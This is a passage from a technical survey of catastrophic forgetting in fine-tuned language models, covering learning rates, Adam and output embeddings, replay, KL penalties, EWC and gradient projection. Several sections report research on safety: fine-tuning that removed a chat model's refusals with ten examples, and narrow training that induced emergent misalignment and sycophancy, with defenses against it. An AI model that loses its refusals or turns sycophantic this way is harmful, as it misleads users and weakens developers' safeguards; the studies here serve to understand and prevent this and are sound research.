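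Limited capacity may explain some of the forgetting, since a longer-trained model has more to overwrite, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate also matters. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations at a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

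A language model can fit its fine-tuning data in many ways, and the learning rate affects which one it reaches. A lower learning rate made no difference to the final damage in the linear example because that model trained on a single example, so every path ended at the same weights.

Rofin and colleagues traced part of the effect to individual steps. As they lengthened a step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion, but each added unit of length reduced the loss by less, because the loss curves upwards. Larger steps therefore cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

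To see how this adds up, suppose that a step of size $s$ rotates the representations by $s$ units and lowers the loss by $0.10s - 0.03s^2$. If these figures stay constant and all the rotations add together, lowering the loss by 0.7 requires the following:

| Step size | Steps needed | Total rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 702 | 7.0 |

Halving the largest step size reduces the rotation by almost a fifth. Lowering the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 barely reduces it but takes almost ten times as many steps. Marek and colleagues found the same pattern in their small models, where lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, the number of steps needed to reach the target was inversely proportional to it, so a rate ten times lower required ten times as many steps.

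### Why the pretraining schedule matters

The curvature of the loss limits how large the learning rate can be. On a simple quadratic loss with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. The distance shrinks only if $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2, so training is stable only while the curvature is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001.

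The curvature in the steepest direction, known as the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it is close to this limit. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit, so the model can move into a sharper region. Fine-tuning steps of a given size then do more harm. In the example above, doubling the curvature term from 0.03 to 0.06 increases the total rotation caused by steps of size 1 from 10 to 17.5.

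Sharpness takes too much computation to measure directly in large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. Two of their models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were pretrained for a long phase at a constant learning rate and then at a declining one. In both, the estimated sharpness was flat during the first phase and rose steeply during the second. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to decline.

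If the number of pretraining tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have risen steadily during the constant phase. The jump is therefore evidence against a simple capacity explanation. It does not rule capacity out, because pretraining loss usually falls quickly as the learning rate declines, which suggests the model is also storing more. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not prove that the decline caused the rise in sharpness.

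In a separate test, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at higher rates forgot less. The models had the same size and pretraining loss, so a difference in capacity probably doesn't explain this result. Learning rates and capacity both seem to matter, and a nearly full model would have to overwrite something even at the best learning rate.

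Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. But they compared models by training loss and did not report how well each one performed on new examples of that task, so their results can't show what that rate is.

### Tokens that the new data rarely use

Even at a well-chosen learning rate, changes to some parameters can cause far more forgetting than changes to others. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for these parameters by holding one group fixed throughout training and measuring how much less the model forgot. In their main experiments, they trained models on 40 million tokens of new text, usually Korean, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code.

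Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings. These are the rows of a model's last weight matrix, one for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model takes the inner product of its row $w_t$ with a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. For each row, Han and colleagues start from the gradient of the loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,h \;\text{ if } t \text{ is the correct token}, \qquad p_t\,h \;\text{ otherwise}$$

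where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$. When a token is correct, training raises its score. At every other position, training lowers its score slightly, because softmax makes all the tokens compete for a total probability of 1. A token that never appears in the new data receives only the downward pushes. In Korean text, this happens to tokens for many English words.

Each push is tiny, because the model already gives these tokens very low probabilities. With plain gradient descent the rows would hardly move. Adam, however, divides each parameter's average gradient $\hat m$ by the typical size of its recent gradients:

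$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are about equal, so the parameter moves by nearly the full learning rate, as in the earlier Adam example. The pushes on absent tokens are unusually consistent because the vectors $h$ for different passages have much in common.

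The remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only. A parameter there with a steady gradient of 0.00000005, which is typical of the output embeddings in these models, moves by 83% of the learning rate with the usual $\epsilon$ and by 0.05% with the higher one. A more active parameter in the same layer, with a gradient of 0.00002, would still move by 17%. The change therefore slows the rows for tokens absent from the new data far more than those for tokens that appear in it.

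The table gives the results for training on Korean. Forgetting is the average rise in loss, in the natural-logarithm units used earlier.

| Model | Forgetting, usual ε | Forgetting, higher ε | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
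| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

All seven models learned Korean at least as well as before. The result for Pythia-410M is the least reliable, because the table uses three training runs, and over six runs the average reduction was only 32.7% and the model learned 7% less Korean. An eighth model, Pythia-160M, broke down completely at its best learning rate for Korean, and the higher $\epsilon$ did not help until the researchers lowered that rate.

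The freezing experiments support the explanation. Freezing only the output-embedding parameters with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing how much they learned. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the middle layers removed at most 12%. Freezing input embeddings made almost no difference, because an input token's row receives a gradient only when that token appears.

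Where in the model forgetting occurs depends on the data, however. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, fixing the whole output layer removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Fixing the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removed 28% and 40%, but it also removed 4% to 6% of the learning because old and new abilities share those layers.

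Developers can estimate this risk before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculate what share of the old text consists of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657. The share also gave the right order for two other models. But it cannot predict the amount of forgetting, since Korean caused eight times as much as code even though its share was only slightly higher.

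### Recovering abilities that seem lost

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented facts so that they knew exactly what a model could have learned and when. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

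Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half, whose facts did not appear in the retraining. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and a copy from the end of the second task got 96%. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly lost its ability to apply its knowledge to the task, and call this spurious forgetting.

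The 10% figure is the share of answers whose first token is right, while the 96% figure is the share that match in full. The second measure is stricter, so the difference in measures can't explain the recovery. The design is convincing because a model that had lost the facts about the second group could not have relearned them from the first.

Refusals recovered just as quickly. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples meant to make it absolutely obedient reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, since ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse almost anything, and a test of only harmful requests would not detect that.

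Zheng and colleagues traced the early damage partly to the lowest layers. Freezing these layers raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that used no stored data reached at most 22%. But when Han and colleagues froze the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B during training on Korean, the model forgot more and learned less. Absent tokens were probably a much smaller problem in Zheng's experiment, because both of its tasks used the same kind of English question.

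Two methods from 2026 repair a model after fine-tuning without using its original training data. The simpler one, from *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. It uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into independent components of different sizes, then keeps the large components and discards the rest. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median size. The idea is that the new task produces a few large components, while the noise of training on small batches produces many small ones that can damage other abilities.

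Abro and Tahir tested this on two models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks and then scored on nine unrelated benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 percentage points and raised 55 by at least as much. On average, the repair reversed 80.9% of the damage and kept 73.1% of the gains and 97.3% of the performance on the fine-tuning task. In the worst case, medical training cut a model's score on school mathematics from 93% to 1%, and the repair brought it back to about 82%. A simple weighted average of the old and new weights reversed 76.3% of the damage but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

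These results show that much of the damage can be separated from what the model learned in fine-tuning. But the repair puts back part of the original weights, so its success doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the lost abilities. Restoring all of the original weights would reverse all of the damage even if fine-tuning had completely erased those abilities.

The other method, *HyperRepair* by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that reads and corrects the model's internal activity just before the output layer. A gate is meant to switch the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the fine-tuning domain. A second network, trained on other fine-tuned versions of the same original model, generates the correction from a summary of how the new version's activity has changed on 150 general prompts.

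The researchers tested the method on six fine-tuned models from domains that the generating network had not seen. Repair raised the models' average score on 15 general benchmarks from about 82% of the original models' score to 93.4%. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their performance in the fine-tuning domain. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to classify voice commands, had fallen from 39.3% to zero on a set of mathematics problems, and the repair raised its score to 35.8%.

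The added network is only about 0.13% of the model's size, so it probably drew on mathematical ability that remained in the fine-tuned weights rather than supplying all of it. But Tang and colleagues trained their correction networks on general questions with correct answers, and some repaired models scored higher than the originals. On one benchmark, a Qwen model scored 51.4% originally, 53.8% after fine-tuning and 65.4% after repair. Part of the improvement must therefore be new learning, but how much can't be determined from the average.

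Some forgetting is easier to prevent than to reverse. When Han and colleagues trained models on Korean, preventing the shared movement in the output embeddings of absent tokens removed at least 39% of the forgetting, but undoing it after training never recovered more than 5%. The same embeddings also contained smaller changes that partly compensated for the shared movement, and removing these increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Once a model has adjusted to a harmful change, reversing that change alone may no longer help, so a failed repair does not prove that the ability is lost.

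## Replay: keeping retained data in the objective

With replay, the model minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the optimised data, $L_{\text{replay}}$ is a loss on retained text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Many developers mix retained text into the fine-tuning data. If retained text makes up a fraction $p$ of the mixture, the average loss is $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + pL_{\text{replay}}$, which has the same minimiser as the objective above with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A mixture with 1% retained text has $\lambda \approx 0.01$, and an even mixture has $\lambda = 1$.

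### Next-token loss and KL divergence

The replay loss has two common forms. The first is the ordinary next-token training loss, with each token of the retained text as the target. The second, the KL form, uses the text only as context. At each position, it penalises the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities for the next token, $p(y)$, and the current model's, $q(y)$.

Marek and colleagues show that the two forms agree on average when the original model wrote the text. At each position, that model chose token $y$ with probability $p(y)$, so the expected next-token loss is

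$$-\sum_y p(y) \ln q(y) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the original model, which stays frozen. It adds nothing to the gradient, so the two losses have the same expected gradient.

On any single token, however, the gradients differ. With next-token loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is $q$ with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token in the text, which is the gap from the three-factor formula. With KL, the gradient is $q - p$.

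In the earlier example, the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.6. The KL gradient on the "yes" logit is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a training step raises that logit. The next-token gradient is −0.4 if the sampled answer is "yes" and +0.6 if it is "no". Its average, 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2, matches the KL gradient, but its standard deviation is 0.4, twice the size of that average. Averaging over 400 independent samples like this one would cut the standard deviation to 0.02, but small replay batches leave much more noise.

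Next-token loss gives noisy gradients even before the model has forgotten anything. At the start of fine-tuning, $q$ equals $p$, so the KL gradient is exactly zero, but the next-token gradient already moves the weights in random directions.

If the text comes from somewhere else, the same predictions no longer minimise both losses. Suppose "no" follows this question 70% of the time in the replay text. Next-token loss then pulls the probability of "yes" towards 0.3, while KL still holds it at 0.8. The difference is usually small on the model's own pretraining data, which the model has already learned to predict, but on unfamiliar text, training with next-token loss is further fine-tuning.

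### One per cent of pretraining data

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple measured how much pretraining data a fine-tuning mixture needs to limit forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 domains such as arXiv papers, emails and computer code. The fine-tuning sets contained 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and pretraining data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture, for a total of 1,500 runs. For each run, they reported results from the point where the loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest.

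Adding 1% of pretraining data was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, and it barely affected the loss on the new domain. The researchers fitted a formula to the rise in pretraining loss:

$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the constants differ by domain. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting because the model can train for longer before it overfits. Replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model. For arXiv papers, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying $N$ by 6.4.

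The table applies the fitted constants to the smallest model and the largest fine-tuning set. The results are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Domain | $B$ | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| GitHub code | 1,512 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

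Replay helps most with mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from web text, and least with Wikipedia, which resembles it. In every domain, about 0.05 of the remaining rise is the constant $E$, which replay does not affect. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to their fine-tuning learning rate. It was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, so it undid some of the benefit of the final decline in learning rate. They would expect some rise even from further training on pretraining data alone.

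The linear model with a spare weight suggests why so little replay works. In that model, several settings of the weights fit the new example, but only one of them leaves the retained outputs unchanged. Any positive $\lambda$, however small, makes that setting the best one, although training may take many steps to reach it when $\lambda$ is small. A large network with spare capacity may behave similarly. The dilution argument from the earlier section can't explain the effect, because the new data in a 1% mixture have 99 times the weight of the retained data.

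The formula also extrapolated fairly well. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and sets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models on larger sets with an average error of 0.83%. But that is a percentage of the whole loss, and the error is much larger relative to the rise in loss from fine-tuning. On a loss of 3, the error would be about 0.025, while the predicted rise for the largest model on arXiv papers without replay is only about 0.11.

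A 1% mixture uses very little pretraining text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best loss on the new domain. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the supply further, a small pool was enough for short runs, but in long runs the model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

These results cover only pretraining loss. The study did not test whether 1% of web text also preserves abilities that a model gains after pretraining, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

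### Replay text written by the model

Most developers who release a model's weights keep its pretraining data private, so others can't replay it. Marek and colleagues instead have the original model generate the replay text. In a small demonstration, a 2-million-parameter model learned to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training but did not drop when the generated examples were included.

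Generated text also reduced forgetting of ordinary language. The researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematics with a $\lambda$ of 10. A KL penalty reduced forgetting about equally well on real and generated pretraining text, and next-token loss was only slightly less effective.

Their most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pretraining data are not public. It is hard to collect prompts that cover everything such a model has learned, so they gave it only the token that marks the start of a text. Despite its chat training, the model generated text such as medical abstracts, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a chip-design language, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

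A KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, whether it was applied to the generated text or to substitute text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. But next-token loss on the same substitute text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. This fits the explanation suggested by Marek and colleagues, that next-token loss was teaching the model a new body of text while the KL penalty only kept its predictions from changing much.

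This is a single experiment on a fairly small model. The generated text also resembled web pages more than conversations, and the three tests measured knowledge, so the result is only weak evidence about whether this kind of replay would preserve refusals.

When the original data are public, developers can use both kinds of replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adding Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of a computer terminal to Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. Replay made up about 22% of the training examples, but only about 10% of the tokens in the datasets because the terminal examples were so long. It combined some of the model's original instruction data with new answers and reasoning generated by the model. The model's score went from 93.6% to 94.0% on school mathematics, stayed at 90.2% on one test of instruction following,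 and rose from 54% to 72% on a short Welsh science test. These results compare the new model only with the original, so they don't show how much of the old ability would have survived without replay.

### Effects on the new task

Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They mixed fresh web text into the fine-tuning data and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. The best mixtures lowered the loss on new examples by as much as multiplying the amount of fine-tuning data by 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

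Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. It slightly reduced an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep a model from overfitting a small dataset. In a related experiment with code, replay stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had appeared in pretraining.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models, using public datasets in place of the private originals. Without replay, accuracy on web navigation was 32.9%, and replaying general instructions raised it by up to 4.5%. Replaying web text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%.

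These experiments used next-token loss on substitute text, the same combination that increased forgetting in the Verilog test. The results are compatible because Kotha and Liang measured performance on the new task, while Marek and colleagues measured old abilities. Substitute text could prevent overfitting and still change the model's earlier behaviour.

Replay takes time, however. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps use old data, a run needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps to cover the same new data. A 1% share lengthens the run by about 1%, and a 50% share doubles it. Using KL also means running the original model to get its probabilities, and generated replay takes time to write the text. But Marek and colleagues found that replay let their small models train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, so the models reached the target loss in less time.

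If the number of training examples is fixed, replay displaces new ones. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 examples, mostly or entirely medical questions. Using 59 of the 256 examples for replay, with answers generated by the original model, reduced the largest drop in score on any of four unrelated tests from 1.56 to 0.68 percentage points. But the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some of the protection may come from training on fewer medical questions.

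Replay also can't make up for everything a model missed in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including a domain's data early in pretraining remained an advantage at every level of replay tested later.

### Which examples to replay

When replay examples are sampled uniformly, many of them are ones the model would have remembered without replay. *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) instead favours examples that the original model got right and the current one gets wrong.

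Finding these examples directly would mean running the current model over all the old data. Bai and colleagues avoid this by sorting the old examples into bins, such as by language or by the original model's loss. Each training step already shows whether the model gets its replayed examples right, so they track the share forgotten in each bin and draw more examples from the bins with higher shares. Suppose there are two bins of equal size, and the model has forgotten 30% of one and 2% of the other. With uniform sampling, 16% of the replayed examples would be forgotten ones. Sampling the bins in proportion to their forgetting rates raises this to 28%.

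With the same amount of compute, the method beat uniform replay at judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, and translating into English. It selected at least twice as many forgotten examples.

More elaborate methods did no better than uniform sampling. Two of them scored candidate examples with the current model and kept the better half. Bai and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes a third as much compute as training on it. Since two examples are scored for each one kept, selection adds two thirds to the compute per training example, and the compute needed for 100 random examples covers only 60 selected ones. Methods that chose all their examples before fine-tuning did worst, because the selection could not reflect what the new task would damage.

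*SuRe* (2025) proposes keeping the most surprising examples, those on which the model has a high loss. High loss can indicate forgetting, but it can also mean that the model never learned the example, in which case there is nothing to preserve. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, favouring examples on which the model was uncertain was no better than choosing at random.

Their own method could also neglect small groups of examples, because it concentrates on the bins with the most damage and may miss such groups within the other bins. They did not test for this.

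### What replay leaves unprotected

A replay set is only a sample of what a model should retain, so its value depends on how well it also protects what lies outside the sample. Cho and colleagues had Qwen models generate questions and answers in the style of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and reading. They then measured forgetting on four other benchmarks that were not used to choose or write the replay data.

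Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model to classify the stance of a text lowered its average accuracy on these four benchmarks by 4.3 points. Replaying data from a single benchmark hardly helped, and average accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. Replaying data from all four raised it by 1.1 points. The model learned the new task equally well in each case.

Replaying more varied data also helped when the new task was medical questions. With all four other benchmarks in the replay set, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 96.0% of its previously correct answers on them, 3.0 points more than with the better of two pairs. When Cho and colleagues limited replay to two benchmarks, this model kept 95.7% if it chose them knowing the new task, and 92.9% if they were chosen at random. Smaller models did no better with their own choices than with random ones.

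However, the protected benchmarks were closely related to the replayed ones. Both groups included school mathematics problems and questions about common sense. Alignment, meaning behaviour in line with what developers intend, is a harder case because bad behaviour could appear in almost any conversation.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested replay with Qwen3-8B and a dataset of harmful medical advice that causes emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice but behave well on every other subject, and had only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data did not prevent the broader misalignment. Giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the new task.

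A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off. It also did better than more elaborate methods, including one that removed the part of each update that conflicted with the alignment data and one that kept the model's internal activity on those data close to its original state. But every method that improved alignment also reduced performance on the new task somewhat.

The comparison was probably unfair to mixing. The good examples came from a dataset of paired answers that the model had not written, and the preferred answer was sometimes only the less bad of the two. Training on these answers with next-token loss therefore taught the model some mediocre behaviour, while KL used the same text only as context and preserved the model's original, better-behaved predictions. Generating the answers with the original model would make the test fairer.

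A second experiment showed that this protection can be narrow. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the data proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even on problems it could solve. Examples of the assistant correcting users prevented this on divisor problems only if they were also about divisors, and not if they were about capital cities, for instance. Results varied widely between runs, so this is weaker evidence than the medical experiment. In an earlier talk, *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, Clarke (2025), one of the same researchers, also concluded that fine-tuning on limited alignment data does not prevent spillover.

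Better-chosen examples can do much more. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four domains: code, law, medicine and security. They mixed in 5% harmless examples, about 270 per domain, from a broad instruction dataset. In one version, they chose these at random. In another, they chose answers that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals because too many made the model incoherent. The table shows averages over the four domains, with one run per domain.

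| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the training domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| 5% random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% random prompts, model's own answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty on the new data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |

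Higher figures in the middle column mean the model learned the narrow task better. Even random examples removed most of the broad misalignment without reducing the model's learning of that task.

This seems to contradict Azarbal and colleagues, who used a similar number of examples. One likely reason is that the harmless examples here were more varied. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results in a further test that mixed in a more diverse safety dataset. The two studies also scored answers differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, whereas Azarbal and colleagues counted one as aligned only if it scored at least 80. A model that gave many answers scoring around 50 would look safe on the first measure and badly misaligned on the second.

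The two KL penalties also apply to different data. Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to the alignment data, but Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the new training data, where it opposes what the model is supposed to learn and can block learning. On arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the KL version stayed at 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, which did not require the model to contradict what it already knew, the KL version scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning (44.6% against 41.6%). A KL penalty on retained text restricts new learning only to the extent that the learning also changes the model's predictions on that text.

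## Restricting the update: penalties, projections and low-rank changes

Replay needs retained text throughout fine-tuning. Other methods restrict how the parameters can move, using a summary of the old data, a few stored examples or just the weights. Awasthi and colleagues found that limiting only the distance moved does little to prevent forgetting when the optimised and retained data share directions. Most of these methods therefore also try to control the direction.

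### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old loss with an approximation that fine-tuning can use without the old data. Suppose that training on the old data ended at parameters $\theta^*$. For parameters nearby,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta^*)^\top H (\theta-\theta^*)$$

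where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. As before, there is no first-order term at a minimum. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or $10^{18}$ entries for a billion-parameter model, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. It estimates each diagonal entry with the Fisher information,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

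averaged over old inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ sampled from the model. $F_i$ is large if a small change in parameter $i$ would noticeably change the model's probabilities. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Computing the $F_i$ takes one pass over old data before fine-tuning, and the penalty requires storing two numbers per parameter, $F_i$ and $\theta_i^*$. The full Fisher matrix is the curvature of the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, so EWC is a rough substitute for replay with a KL penalty.

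For example, suppose a model has two weights that start at zero. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$, which is lowest when the weights add up to 1, and the old task's loss is $\tfrac12(100\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. Plain gradient descent on the new loss raises both weights equally, although changing the first raises the old loss 100 times as much. EWC with $\lambda = 0.01$ puts nearly all the change into the second weight.

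| Method | Final weights | Sum (target 1) | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 12.6 |
| EWC | (0.01, 0.98) | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Uniform penalty, same sum as EWC | (0.495, 0.495) | 0.99 | 12.4 |
| Uniform penalty, same damage as EWC | (0.098, 0.098) | 0.20 | 0.49 |

A uniform penalty, which gives every parameter the same weight, shrinks the change in the parameters without altering its direction. It does as little damage as EWC only if it also prevents four fifths of the learning.

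### Where the approximation fails

EWC works perfectly in this example because the old loss treats the two weights separately. Suppose instead that the old loss is $\tfrac12 \times 100(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$, which depends only on the difference between the weights, and that the new task requires $\theta_1 = 1$. The solution (1, 1) satisfies the new task and keeps the old loss at zero. Training with a full-Hessian penalty would find it. But EWC uses only the diagonal entries, which are 100 for each weight and don't show that raising the second weight could cancel the damage from raising the first. EWC therefore leaves the second weight at zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it stops at (0.5, 0), which is halfway to the new task's target and raises the old loss by 12.5.

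The quadratic form can also badly underestimate damage to behaviour that the model shows almost every time. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999. The Fisher information for the difference between its "refuse" and "comply" logits is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Lowering the refusal rate to 50% means reducing that difference by 6.9. The quadratic formula estimates the resulting KL divergence as ½ × 0.001 × 6.9², or 0.024, but the actual value is 0.685, nearly 29 times as large. A penalty of this kind could therefore protect refusals poorly even with an exact Fisher matrix.

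In language models, EWC helps with a sequence of tasks but falls well short of the alternatives. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large on 15 classification tasks in turn and then tested it on all of them. Average accuracy was 7.4% with plain fine-tuning, 45.1% with EWC, 54.2% with replay and 76.5% with training on all the tasks together. The conference version (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) attributes EWC's weakness in large language models to the diagonal approximation. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) found that even a uniform penalty gave a better trade-off than EWC in a small network that learned to recognise even digits and then odd ones.

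### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Projection methods change the gradient. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), from 2017, stores some examples of each earlier task. At every step it computes the gradient $g$ on the new task and the gradient of the loss on each earlier task's stored examples. If $g$ has a negative inner product with any of these stored-example gradients, a step along $-g$ would raise that task's loss, so GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any of them.

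Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, makes this cheaper by combining all the stored examples into a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. With only one constraint, the closest vector has a simple formula. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, A-GEM uses

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

and otherwise it leaves $g$ alone. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is −0.6 and $g_{\text{ref}}$ has length 1, so $\tilde g = (1,0) + 0.6 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)$. This is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain step would lower the new loss by about 0.1 and raise the old one by 0.06. The projected step lowers the new loss by 0.064 and leaves the old one unchanged to first order.

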